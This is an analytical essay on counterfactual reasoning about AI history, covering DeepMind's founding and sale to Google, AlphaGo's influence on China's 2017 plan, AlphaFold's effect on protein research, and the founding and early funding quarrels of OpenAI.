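# Whether key decisions changed the course of AI, from the founding of DeepMind to 2026

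## How to judge whether a decision changed the course of AI

Between 2010 and 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) grew from a research specialty into a major industry, and histories of that growth tend to center on a few decisions. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015. In 2020 it showed with GPT-3, a model that predicts text, how much a system could improve by being made larger. Several of OpenAI's senior staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT the next month. A year later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In 2026 some of the leading companies paused part of their work.

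People disagree about how much these decisions mattered. Some think a few people's choices brought powerful AI forward by years or settled who would control it. Others think rival companies, cheaper computing and openly published research would have produced similar AI at about the same time, whoever had been in charge. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "mattered" covers several claims, and partly because nobody can test what would have happened without a particular founder.

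They dispute a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had a decision gone otherwise. Historians have reasoned with such claims since Max Weber, and Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, argues that historians identify difference makers this way, which are not quite causes in the philosopher's sense. The distinction is useful for AI because a decision can be part of the chain of events that led to a model and still have made no difference, if another chain would have led to the same model a month later.

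A decision can change the pace of AI or its direction. The pace effect is how much earlier or later a given capability arrived because of the decision. The direction effect is the change in what people built, who built it, under what rules or with what priorities, regardless of when. Suppose a company had never released its chatbot and a rival had released an equally good one ten weeks later. The pace effect of the company's release would be only ten weeks, but the direction effect could still be large if the rival would have kept its research secret or sold only to governments. Evidence for one kind of effect is seldom evidence for the other, and people can easily mistake evidence that something would have happened anyway for evidence that it would have happened in the same way.

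### Choosing the baseline

A counterfactual needs a baseline, a specific alternative to compare with what actually happened. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes a minimal-rewrite rule for choosing one: the imagined change should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible. Changing one fact means changing others that depend on it, and the writer has to invent those changes too. After five or six inventions, the conclusion depends more on the writer than on the history. A small change leaves in place the people, prices and rivalries for which there is evidence.

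The answer to "What if there had been no OpenAI?" probably depends on why the company didn't exist. If the founders had never met, they would presumably have worked elsewhere, and their backers' money would have gone elsewhere too. If the funding had fallen through, they might have tried again the next year. A law against such companies would have stopped OpenAI's rivals as well.

Imagining that OpenAI was founded a year later changes much less than imagining that it was never founded. The same people do the same thing, in a field that has moved on by a year. The delay scenario is useful for judging how much a one-year head start mattered, while the scenario without OpenAI is useful for judging whether anyone else would have filled the gap. Someone could consistently believe that a year's delay would have made very little difference and that OpenAI's absence would have made a great deal,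 for instance if they thought the group was unusual but spent its early years waiting for better chips.

It helps if somebody considered the alternative at the time. If a founder nearly refused an offer, or managers argued over a release date, the record contains some evidence of what would have happened otherwise. But this rule favours last-minute choices, which are easy to imagine going differently, over slow causes such as the price of computing, which no small change could remove. Psychologists have found a similar bias in everyday thought. When people imagine an outcome undone, they tend to change a later event in the sequence rather than an earlier one, even when changing either would have prevented the outcome. A dramatic weekend in a boardroom will therefore seem more decisive than a decade of chip design, whether or not it was.

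### The argument that structure decides

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if the actual person or group had not. The argument that replaceability is high in AI starts from the competitive structure, meaning the rivals, incentives, capital and shared knowledge each actor faces when making a decision. This argument combines an old observation about science with a theory about competition.

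Researchers often make the same discovery independently, which sociologists call multiple discovery. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He saw further confirmation in the fact that scholars had been rediscovering this idea for centuries. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, had gone further. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he treats all discoveries as multiples in principle, so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs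 explaining.

AI in the 2010s met Merton's conditions about as well as any field could. Researchers published their methods within months, moved between employers and bought the same chips. In February 2025, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the price of computing determines when a breakthrough happens. The idea of training neural networks by gradient descent, in which a program adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, had little effect for a long time because the necessary computing cost too much. If the idea had come late instead, computing would have been so cheap that any doctoral student could experiment, and one of them would probably have found it. The breakthrough was therefore unlikely to come much earlier or much later than it did.

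Dafoe's argument about computing concerns invention. His theory of competition, which he developed in a doctoral thesis on technological determinism and the paper that came out of it, concerns what people do with an invention afterwards. It runs as follows:

1. When a new technology appears, any group is free to ignore it.
2. Some group adopts it and gains an economic or military advantage.
3. The others then either adopt it too or lose resources to the group that did.
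4. After enough rounds, the ways of living that survive are those that made use of the technology, whatever most people wanted at the start.

Earlier scholars objected to technological determinism by saying that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that it is "military–economic competition that forces us through". Competition can have this effect without an actual war or bankruptcy, because people foresee it and act before it comes.

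Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The regime gathered the country's gunmakers and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without the technology for roughly two centuries. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. Dafoe also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Local power stations fitted British ideas of local control and lasted until the Second World War made their extra cost too great.

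Both cases support the theory but also show its limits. A society held out against a superior technology for two hundred years, until a stronger rival arrived. The theory predicts that such a choice will fail under pressure, but not when. AI companies watch one another month by month, so the pressure on them is presumably strong and any holdout short. The theory is also limited in predicting the direction of change. Selection favors whatever gives an advantage, so people can still choose among designs, owners and rules that compete about equally well.

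If the leading lab had not existed, the wait for the same result would depend partly on how many rivals were pursuing it. Suppose each rival has a 30% chance of reaching the result in any year. With one rival, the average wait is about 3.3 years. With five, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the average wait falls to 1.2 years. This assumes that the five work independently. If all of them are waiting for somebody else to prove that the approach works before they spend money on it, the wait could be longer than with a single determined rival.

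### The argument that particular actors decide

Lists of multiples show that independent discovery can happen, but not how often, because nobody compiles the discoveries that had only one author. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy gathered studies that try to measure the rate, which turns out to be low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. Assuming people are on average halfway through a project, Clancy puts the risk per project at around 2.5%. A near-complete record of work on protein structures from 1999 to 2017 gives 2.9%. Formal disputes over who invented first affected about 0.02% of successful American patent applications.

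Clancy calculates that if a researcher drops an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. This is far from the near-inevitability Merton described. Clancy cautions that the yearly chance may rise as knowledge fills in around the gap, and that an average over all papers is weak evidence about the most important ones. He concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and uncommon for the rest.

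Many researchers knew that a machine with general intelligence would be important, but at any given date far fewer agreed on which method would produce one. Few people work on a method that most experts consider a dead end. It is therefore most plausible that someone else would have produced a result anyway when many researchers were already pursuing it, and least plausible when the result was the first demonstration that an unfashionable approach works.

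Shared knowledge also matters more than the structural argument usually implies. Clancy describes two periods when politics cut scientists off from one another. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research subjects drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built whole subfields that Americans had barely touched. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that the reunion had no clearly dramatic effect on the overall quality of mathematics. Separation seems to change the direction of research more reliably than its pace. This evidence suggests that AI companies that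 stop publishing will become harder to replace and more different from one another.

Early choices may also lock in a path. Dafoe describes what scholars call technological momentum, in which a country that has built spread-out cities around the car finds it hard to recover a dense, walkable centre because of the money already spent. An AI industry could get stuck in a similar way with one chip design or one kind of model. Dafoe doubts that this happens often, and thinks the technologies that won, such as fossil fuels over early wind and solar power, mostly won on cost. Maas leans the other way in *No True Scotland*. He has collected cases of surprising technological divergence among premodern societies, and argues that technology has more workable paths, and broader ones, than people assume, though he also asks how far such cases apply to the modern world. Clancy, in an essay summarised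 in the Progress Forum's digest *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a position between them, arguing that different histories would change the timing, sequence and details of technology but still arrive at similar basic paradigms. If Clancy is right, a decision could matter a good deal over ten years but probably not much over two hundred.

The number of possible substitutes also matters. A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, needs specialised staff, a great many chips and someone prepared to pay for them. Dafoe's doctoral student with a cheap computer can rediscover an algorithm but cannot train a frontier model. If ten organisations are able to make a given attempt and one in five is willing, there are only two real substitutes. Even when a discovery is ready to be made, it needs someone who can make it. The MIT Press Reader's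 *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* argues that discovery depends on what a particular scientist or group happens to know, and on contingency.

Dafoe thinks individuals can matter even if his theory is right. He told 80,000 Hours that in crises and other pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room, and gave this as a reason for joining DeepMind, where he could advise its founders. This view is compatible with his theory if structural forces determine long-run outcomes but individuals can affect short-run ones. Most disputes about AI concern periods of six months to five years, for which neither the theory nor this view gives a clear answer.

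### Why the gap between two labs does not measure the difference

To judge how a decision affected the pace of AI, we need to estimate the counterfactual delay, which is the extra time a result would have taken without the decision. The follower lag, the observed time between the first group reaching a result and the next group matching it, is tempting evidence, but it measures something different.

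If lab A publishes a new kind of model in month 0 and lab B matches it in month 12, the follower lag is twelve months. The next step is to estimate when the model would have appeared without lab A's project.

- Lab B may have been on its own schedule, paying no attention to A. Then B still finishes in month 12, and the delay is twelve months.
- A's paper may have prompted B to start. Without the paper, B starts for some other reason in, say, month 6, needs the same twelve months of work, and finishes in month 18. The delay is eighteen months, and could be longer if B had also learned from A which experiments to skip.
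- B may have been about to publish the same result in month 2. Seeing that A had got there first, it dropped the paper and took on a bigger project, which came out in month 12. Without A, the world waits two months.

An outsider would see the same dates in all of these stories. Let *A* be the month in which the first lab succeeds, *B* the month in which the second does, and *B\** the month in which the second would have succeeded without the first. The follower lag is *B* − *A*, and the counterfactual delay is *B\** − *A*. These are equal only if *B\** equals *B*, which means that the first lab's success had no net effect on when the second succeeded. With several rivals, *B\** is the month in which the earliest of them would have succeeded without the first lab, and that rival may not be the one that actually came second.

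Publication can make whoever was first look either harder or easier to replace than they were. Clancy points out that scientists and inventors check whether something has already been done before they try it, since most of the credit goes to whoever was first. Publication therefore prevents some rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened, which makes the first discoverer look more indispensable than they were. In a commercial race, a published success can instead draw in imitators who would otherwise have stayed away, which makes the leader look easier to replace than it was. GPT-3 is an example of this problem, because other companies matched it only after OpenAI had described it in public.

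We can tell the stories apart only if we know what lab B was doing before month 0. A budget request or a half-finished training run from that time is better evidence than any number of later launch dates.

### How a delay can shrink

If the counterfactual delay for one model is twelve months, later models would not necessarily have come twelve months late too, because chips keep getting cheaper and investors' money keeps accumulating during the delay.

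Suppose each new model arrives as soon as its chips and money are ready and its builders have had eighteen months to learn from the previous model. The chips and money are ready in month 0 for the first model, month 24 for the second and month 48 for the third. Without lab A, the first model arrives a year late.

| Model | Chips and money ready | Actual date | Date without lab A | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
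| First | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Second | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Third | Month 48 | Month 48 | Month 48 | None |

The second model has to wait for lessons from the late first one, but the hardware is ready by then, and the third model arrives when it would have without the year's delay. Dafoe notes a similar recovery in Germany and Japan, which returned to their earlier path of growth less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War. The comparison favors the structural view, because those countries could copy technology that already existed abroad, while AI labs would have nobody to copy if they were all late.

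The table also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the chips and money would have come on the same dates regardless. If investors provided the money because the first model impressed them, the second and third budgets also arrive a year late, in months 36 and 60, and the delay stays at twelve months. Whether funding depends on demonstrations or would grow without them is therefore one of the main questions in any argument about pace. Effects on direction may last even if the delay shrinks. For example, a company that came to control the market during the lost year may still control it long after the models have caught up.

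### Four kinds of evidence and how each goes wrong

Arguments about AI's history draw on follower lags, departures from trend, the testimony of participants and models of investment.

Follower lags are easy to collect because release dates are public. The typical mistake, as in the worked example, is to treat the lag as the counterfactual delay. The lag also depends on what counts as matching the leader. A model that equals the leader on one test but trails it on five others is an early follower by some definitions and not a follower by others.

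One way to judge a decision is to plot a measure of progress over time, such as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and check whether the line bends after the decision. Dafoe is impressed by how straight some of these lines are, especially Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the density of transistors on a chip. The most common mistake is to treat the trend as what would have happened without the decision, when it already includes the effects of that decision and hundreds of others. A line can stay straight because of one company's effort, and the chip industry did plan its work around meeting Moore's law for decades. A bend may also have a different cause from the same year. Trend lines also reveal little about the direction of AI, since they measure how much progress was made but not who made it.

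Participants can report details that charts leave out, such as which options were considered, who hesitated and why. But they didn't have access to their rivals' plans, so they can't report what those rivals would have done. Their interests may also bias their accounts. A founder may exaggerate how much depended on him, or he may say that the technology was coming in any case, as OpenAI's founders did about AI, which helps justify building it. Statements from before the event deserve more trust than memoirs, though even a private email may have been written to persuade its recipient.

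Models of investment assume a link between money and progress, change the amount of money and calculate the new date. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows fourfold each year, and that a new company's arrival doubles what the whole field spends on it. Compute doubles every six months at that rate, so the arrival brought progress forward by six months. Now suppose that three-quarters of the new money would have gone to other AI labs anyway. If the field spent 1 unit before the company arrived, it would have spent 1.75 without the company and 2 with it, so the gain falls to a little over one month. The true share can't be determined from this calculation. These models typically go wrong by presenting an assumption about replaceability as a finding.

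Conclusions about whether a decision changed the course of AI tend to depend on the evidence chosen. Dafoe found that scholars of technology who study events close up, through conversations and individual decisions, mostly conclude that people were in control, while those who study long periods from a distance mostly conclude that people were not. Historians of AI will therefore usually find decisive individuals if they rely on interviews and none if they rely on charts of trends. We can be more confident in a conclusion when both kinds of evidence support it, and most confident when a rival's own records from before the decision show what that rival was about to do.

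## The founding of DeepMind in 2010 and its sale to Google in 2014

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a recent doctorate in neuroscience, spoke at a conference in San Francisco about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do any intellectual task a person can. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, funded the conference. According to Hodson's *1843* magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. That November he officially founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a New Zealander who shared his interest in AGI, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days.

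DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told a Stanford audience, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), that the few British venture capitalists he approached were "quite confused". Their confusion was understandable, because most AI research took place in universities and dealt with narrow tasks, and neural networks had not yet had their breakthrough in image recognition. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentator's essay on the company, compares Thiel's investment to buying a lottery ticket.

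Thiel invested £1.4m of DeepMind's first £2m. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) describes how Hassabis won him over at a party by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Hassabis met Elon Musk through Thiel, and Musk invested $5m. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested later. A comment under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, apparently by Tallinn, puts his fund's eventual stake at about 1%. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25m, more than half of it from a representative of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing.

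A small change could have prevented all this. If Thiel had found the chess conversation dull, DeepMind would have lost its main early backer and its introduction to Musk. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he would have found a way to do this work "in academia or wherever". But a university department could not easily have hired dozens of researchers to pursue one program. Hodson suggests that hiring the best people early may have been DeepMind's greatest accomplishment.

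### Why Hassabis sold the company

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported a price above $500m, and most later accounts give $650m. Hassabis had at least three alternatives. He could have sold to Facebook, which offered more money, sold to Musk, who also made a bid, or kept DeepMind independent.

Hassabis now presents the sale as a financial necessity. According to Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*, he thought he needed about $7 billion to keep up with the technology giants but could barely raise $10 million, while those companies were offering his researchers up to $10 million each. Hodson, however, writes that Hassabis "didn't need to sell" because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Hodson spoke to 25 sources, most of them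 anonymous, but Hassabis declined to meet.

The $25m round of 2013 doesn't fit well with Hassabis's memory of barely raising $10m, though the two accounts may describe different periods. DeepMind probably had enough money for another year or two of experiments on simple games, but far too little for what followed. In 2017 it lost £282m, about ten times what it had raised in the rounds described here, and it would have needed extraordinarily high sales of games to cover that loss.

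Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for his biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the book's account of the bids. Hassabis turned down Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Thiel had stopped investing in late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer thinks OpenAI and Anthropic later proved that an independent lab could raise the money, though with difficulty. But they are weak evidence that DeepMind could have done so in 2013, because they approached investors after years of successes in deep learning, including some by DeepMind.

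Selling to Facebook would probably have changed the pace of DeepMind's research very little. Facebook was rich too, and in December 2013 it hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, to start its own lab. Staying independent would have made a larger difference, because DeepMind would have had to run smaller experiments or find something to sell. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, Google's cash freed the scientists to do research without worrying much about revenue.

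The founders also tried to use the sale to decide who would control AGI. Google agreed to an ethics board, and Hodson's sources described a contract that put any AGI under the board's control. Within a few years Hassabis and Suleyman wanted more independence. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to help them leave, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused to let AI leave the core of the company, and Hassabis gave up. The founders had obtained terms that ordinary acquisitions don't include, but those terms didn't give them the power to leave.

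### Whether DeepMind hastened AI

A blurb on the Council on Foreign Relations' page for *The Infinity Machine* credits Hassabis with having "set off the AI revolution". The blurb is promotional, and the council employs the book's author, Mallaby. Hassabis (2026) makes a similar claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, which dates the modern era of AI to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2016. As a founder of DeepMind and its chief executive, he had an obvious reason to see its work as a turning point. Many researchers would instead date the start of the modern era to university research in 2012.

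In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right answer was missing from the five best guesses of their neural network, AlexNet, for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers had trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so almost any laboratory could afford to copy them, and many did. Google had already started its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. In June 2012 the team described a network running on 16,000 processor cores that had learned to recognize cats from unlabelled stills of YouTube videos.

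DeepMind had no part in either result. When Hinton and his two students auctioned their new company in December 2012, Google won with $44m. Microsoft and Baidu also bid, as did DeepMind, which offered about $10m, according to Huxiu. The four bidders came from three continents, and DeepMind had not yet published anything that outsiders considered important. The revival of neural networks was well under way and would have continued without DeepMind.

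DeepMind's own contribution was to combine these networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. DeepMind first tested the program on Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s, giving it only the pixels on the screen and the score. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that for months it couldn't win a point at Pong, the simplest of the games, while the money ran out and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. The December 2013 paper covered seven games, and the program beat an expert human player on three of them.

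Hassabis says that this result made the technology giants take notice. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, says DeepMind had done nothing "of note" by the time of the sale, which is hard to accept. But others had supplied most of the system's parts. The learning rule dated from 1989, the type of network was similar to AlexNet's, and researchers at the University of Alberta had built the Atari test and were trying simpler learning programs on it. Somebody else would surely have combined these parts, though it might have taken a few years because hardly anyone was using reinforcement learning on problems of that size.

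Go is a board game with more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so a program can't win by checking every line of play. AlphaGo first learned from human games which moves were plausible, then improved by playing against itself. During a match, it searched only the most promising continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Hassabis writes that this came "a decade before many experts thought possible".

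This doesn't mean that AlphaGo brought the victory forward by ten years. The experts' predictions were guesses, mostly made before December 2014. That month, researchers at the University of Edinburgh and a team from DeepMind and Google Brain separately showed that a neural network could predict strong players' moves. In November 2015, two Facebook researchers described Darkforest, a program that combined such a network with search. By then AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, but DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016.

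Darkforest is useful evidence because it dates from before Facebook could react to AlphaGo. It played like a strong amateur, far below Lee Sedol's level. Tencent's program Fine Art was beating top professionals online by early 2017, but its makers had read DeepMind's description of the method. Without DeepMind, a machine would probably have beaten the best humans at Go one to three years later, though mastering Go was never DeepMind's purpose.

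It's harder to find an effect on the AI people use today, most of which grew out of language models. DeepMind came late to these. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force, and the LessWrong reviewer adds that DeepMind fell behind because it underestimated the returns to scale around 2019. Reinforcement learning later became important for language models. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training programs on human preferences, which OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Hassabis says Google's Gemini models also use techniques from AlphaGo. DeepMind may therefore have saved later developers some time, but Alberta and OpenAI also had strong reinforcement-learning researchers, who would have supplied part of this knowledge without DeepMind.

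DeepMind may have affected the pace of AI more through other people's reactions than through its own results. Its sale made Google look far ahead of everyone else, and fear of that lead was one motive for founding OpenAI.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

Chinese officials are supposed to have reacted too. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina published in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. A Council on Foreign Relations article calls AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a space program. In an excerpt from *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee notes that the plan came less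 than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world.

The match against Ke Jie came only two months before the plan, too late to have caused it. A government doesn't usually draft a plan for nearly every part of the economy, and get it through a cabinet, in eight weeks. The Seoul match, sixteen months before the plan, is a more plausible influence. Two anonymous professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role, Quartz reported at the time. Neither is known to have said how large the role was.

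Chinese policy on AI had also begun before either match. In July 2015, eight months before the Seoul match, the State Council listed AI among the priorities of Internet Plus, its program for bringing the internet into older industries. In May 2016 several ministries issued a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market of around 100 billion yuan by 2018. The 2017 plan set a much larger target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by 2030, but the government was already moving in that direction. It also had a rival's example to follow, since the White House had published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016.

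AlphaGo probably turned AI from a concern of several Chinese ministries into a national ambition sooner than would otherwise have happened, but there is much less reason to think that China would have ignored AI without it. The effect on investment is also uncertain. Lee writes that Chinese investors responded to the plan by providing 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, but the plan came out more than halfway through that year, so they must have agreed to many of those investments beforehand.

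### AlphaFold and the direction of research

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. Hassabis had been interested in the problem since his student days, and he says that DeepMind started its AlphaFold project as soon as the team got back from Seoul. He thought the problem resembled Go, because in both cases a network could learn which few of a vast number of possibilities were worth exploring.

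In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Laboratories have already measured these shapes but not yet published them. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted shape lies close to the real one. The organizers also calculate how far each group scores above the average entry on each protein and add up the results. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in 2018 (CASP13) and a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020 (CASP14).

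| Contest and measure | AlphaFold | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| CASP13, median GDT on the hardest proteins | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| CASP13, summed lead over the average entry, hardest proteins | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| CASP14, summed lead over the average entry, all proteins | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| CASP14, median error in the position of the protein's backbone | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2's median GDT across all the proteins in CASP14 was 92.4, and the organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

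The first AlphaFold outperformed its rivals in the 2018 contest but used a similar method. Other groups, including Jinbo Xu's in Chicago, were also using deep networks to estimate which parts of a protein lie close together. They would probably have reached AlphaFold's score of 58.9 by the next contest without DeepMind's help. The case of AlphaFold 2 is different because its error was about a third of its nearest rival's.

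That rival was David Baker's group at the University of Washington. In June 2021, six and a half months after the CASP14 results, the group released RoseTTAFold, a program whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. Baker's group had watched DeepMind present its method at the contest, and Baek and colleagues write in the RoseTTAFold paper that they explored designs using related ideas. Because they knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how, the delay would probably have been much longer without DeepMind, and the short gap doesn't show that DeepMind was easy to replace.

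CASP also provides evidence that these arguments usually lack, a record of what DeepMind's rivals could do without AlphaFold 2. The groups submitted their 2020 predictions before any of them had seen it. Baker's group did best among the rivals, with an error of 2.8 ångströms, and even that result owed something to the 2018 version of AlphaFold. At the field's usual speed, the rivals might have needed one or two more contests (two to four years) to match AlphaFold 2. A much longer delay seems unlikely, because the kind of network it relied on was spreading throughout machine learning, and researchers at Facebook had been training language models on protein sequences since 2019. Hassabis recalls that most people thought a solution was ten or twenty years away, but this is again a comparison with forecasts.

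DeepMind's choice of problem is better evidence that it changed the direction of AI. Academic groups would have kept working on protein folding anyway, but few companies would have assigned a large team and a lot of computing to a problem with no product attached. DeepMind then gave the results away, eventually publishing predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Hassabis says that three million researchers now use them, and that he doesn't think every company would have agreed to give them away. He may be right about Facebook, the first bidder he turned down, whose parent company, Meta, disbanded its own protein team in 2023 to concentrate on commercial AI. Other groups would have provided some of this openness, though. Baker's group made RoseTTAFold freely available, and DeepMind published its paper and code on the day *Science* published the Baker group's paper, so competition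 may have led DeepMind to release its work sooner.

The effect was large in biology. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker. A comparable effect is hard to see in the rest of AI, where the leading companies, including Google, put most of their effort into general-purpose models and chatbots. Hassabis would have preferred to build many more specialized systems like AlphaFold first, and has said that he would have kept general AI in the laboratory for longer. In August 2026 he gave up running Google DeepMind, which Jumper had already left for Anthropic. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Hassabis had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and was most animated when talking about Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs.

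## The founding of OpenAI in 2015

On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about AI. Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would earn what people make at start-ups. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

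The email became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. A reader of the court files compiled it with dozens of others in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The emails are better evidence of the founders' reasons than anything the founders said later. However, the two sides chose which emails to release, and Altman was courting a donor when he wrote this one.

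The plan changed several times that year. In June Altman wanted seven to ten researchers and a five-member board (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) that would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world". By November he had settled on a nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. He also thought the planned announcement of $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending, so he told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover any shortfall. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more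 than $90 million from other donors, under a seventh of the promised sum.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers who created AlexNet, was the most important recruit. He was working at Google. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word, and the announcement went out that afternoon. Musk has since called Sutskever the linchpin of OpenAI's success.

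Sutskever could easily have stayed at Google, which was bidding hard to keep him. If he had, OpenAI would probably still have opened, but with fewer good researchers willing to join. Judging by the pay offers, the mission seems to have attracted people whom money alone would not have. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year and raised this to $275,000 the day after the launch, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. If the same people had started an ordinary company with the same budget, they would have struggled to compete with an offer like that.

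### The quarrel over money and control

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large computer clusters mattered less. By July 2017 he had nearly reversed his view, and thought that hardware limited what researchers could discover and that with enough of it they would find the right algorithms.

Sutskever explained part of his reasoning in a progress report, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that until recently, a lab with a large cluster could run more experiments than its rivals but could not run a single large experiment quickly, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips, so it could be a hundred times bigger than one machine could manage. As a result, the smallest cluster a lab needed to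 compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI was seeing this in its own work on the video game Dota 2, where its program kept improving as the team added computing power.

He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. A nonprofit with rich donors could pay that, but he expected spending to grow exponentially and thought the hardware for AGI could eventually cost up to $10 billion.

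In August 2017 the program beat the world's best Dota players one on one, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. He, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had already agreed that this step should be to form a company, but they couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk wanted more than half the shares and the job of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people and his influence fell to about a quarter.

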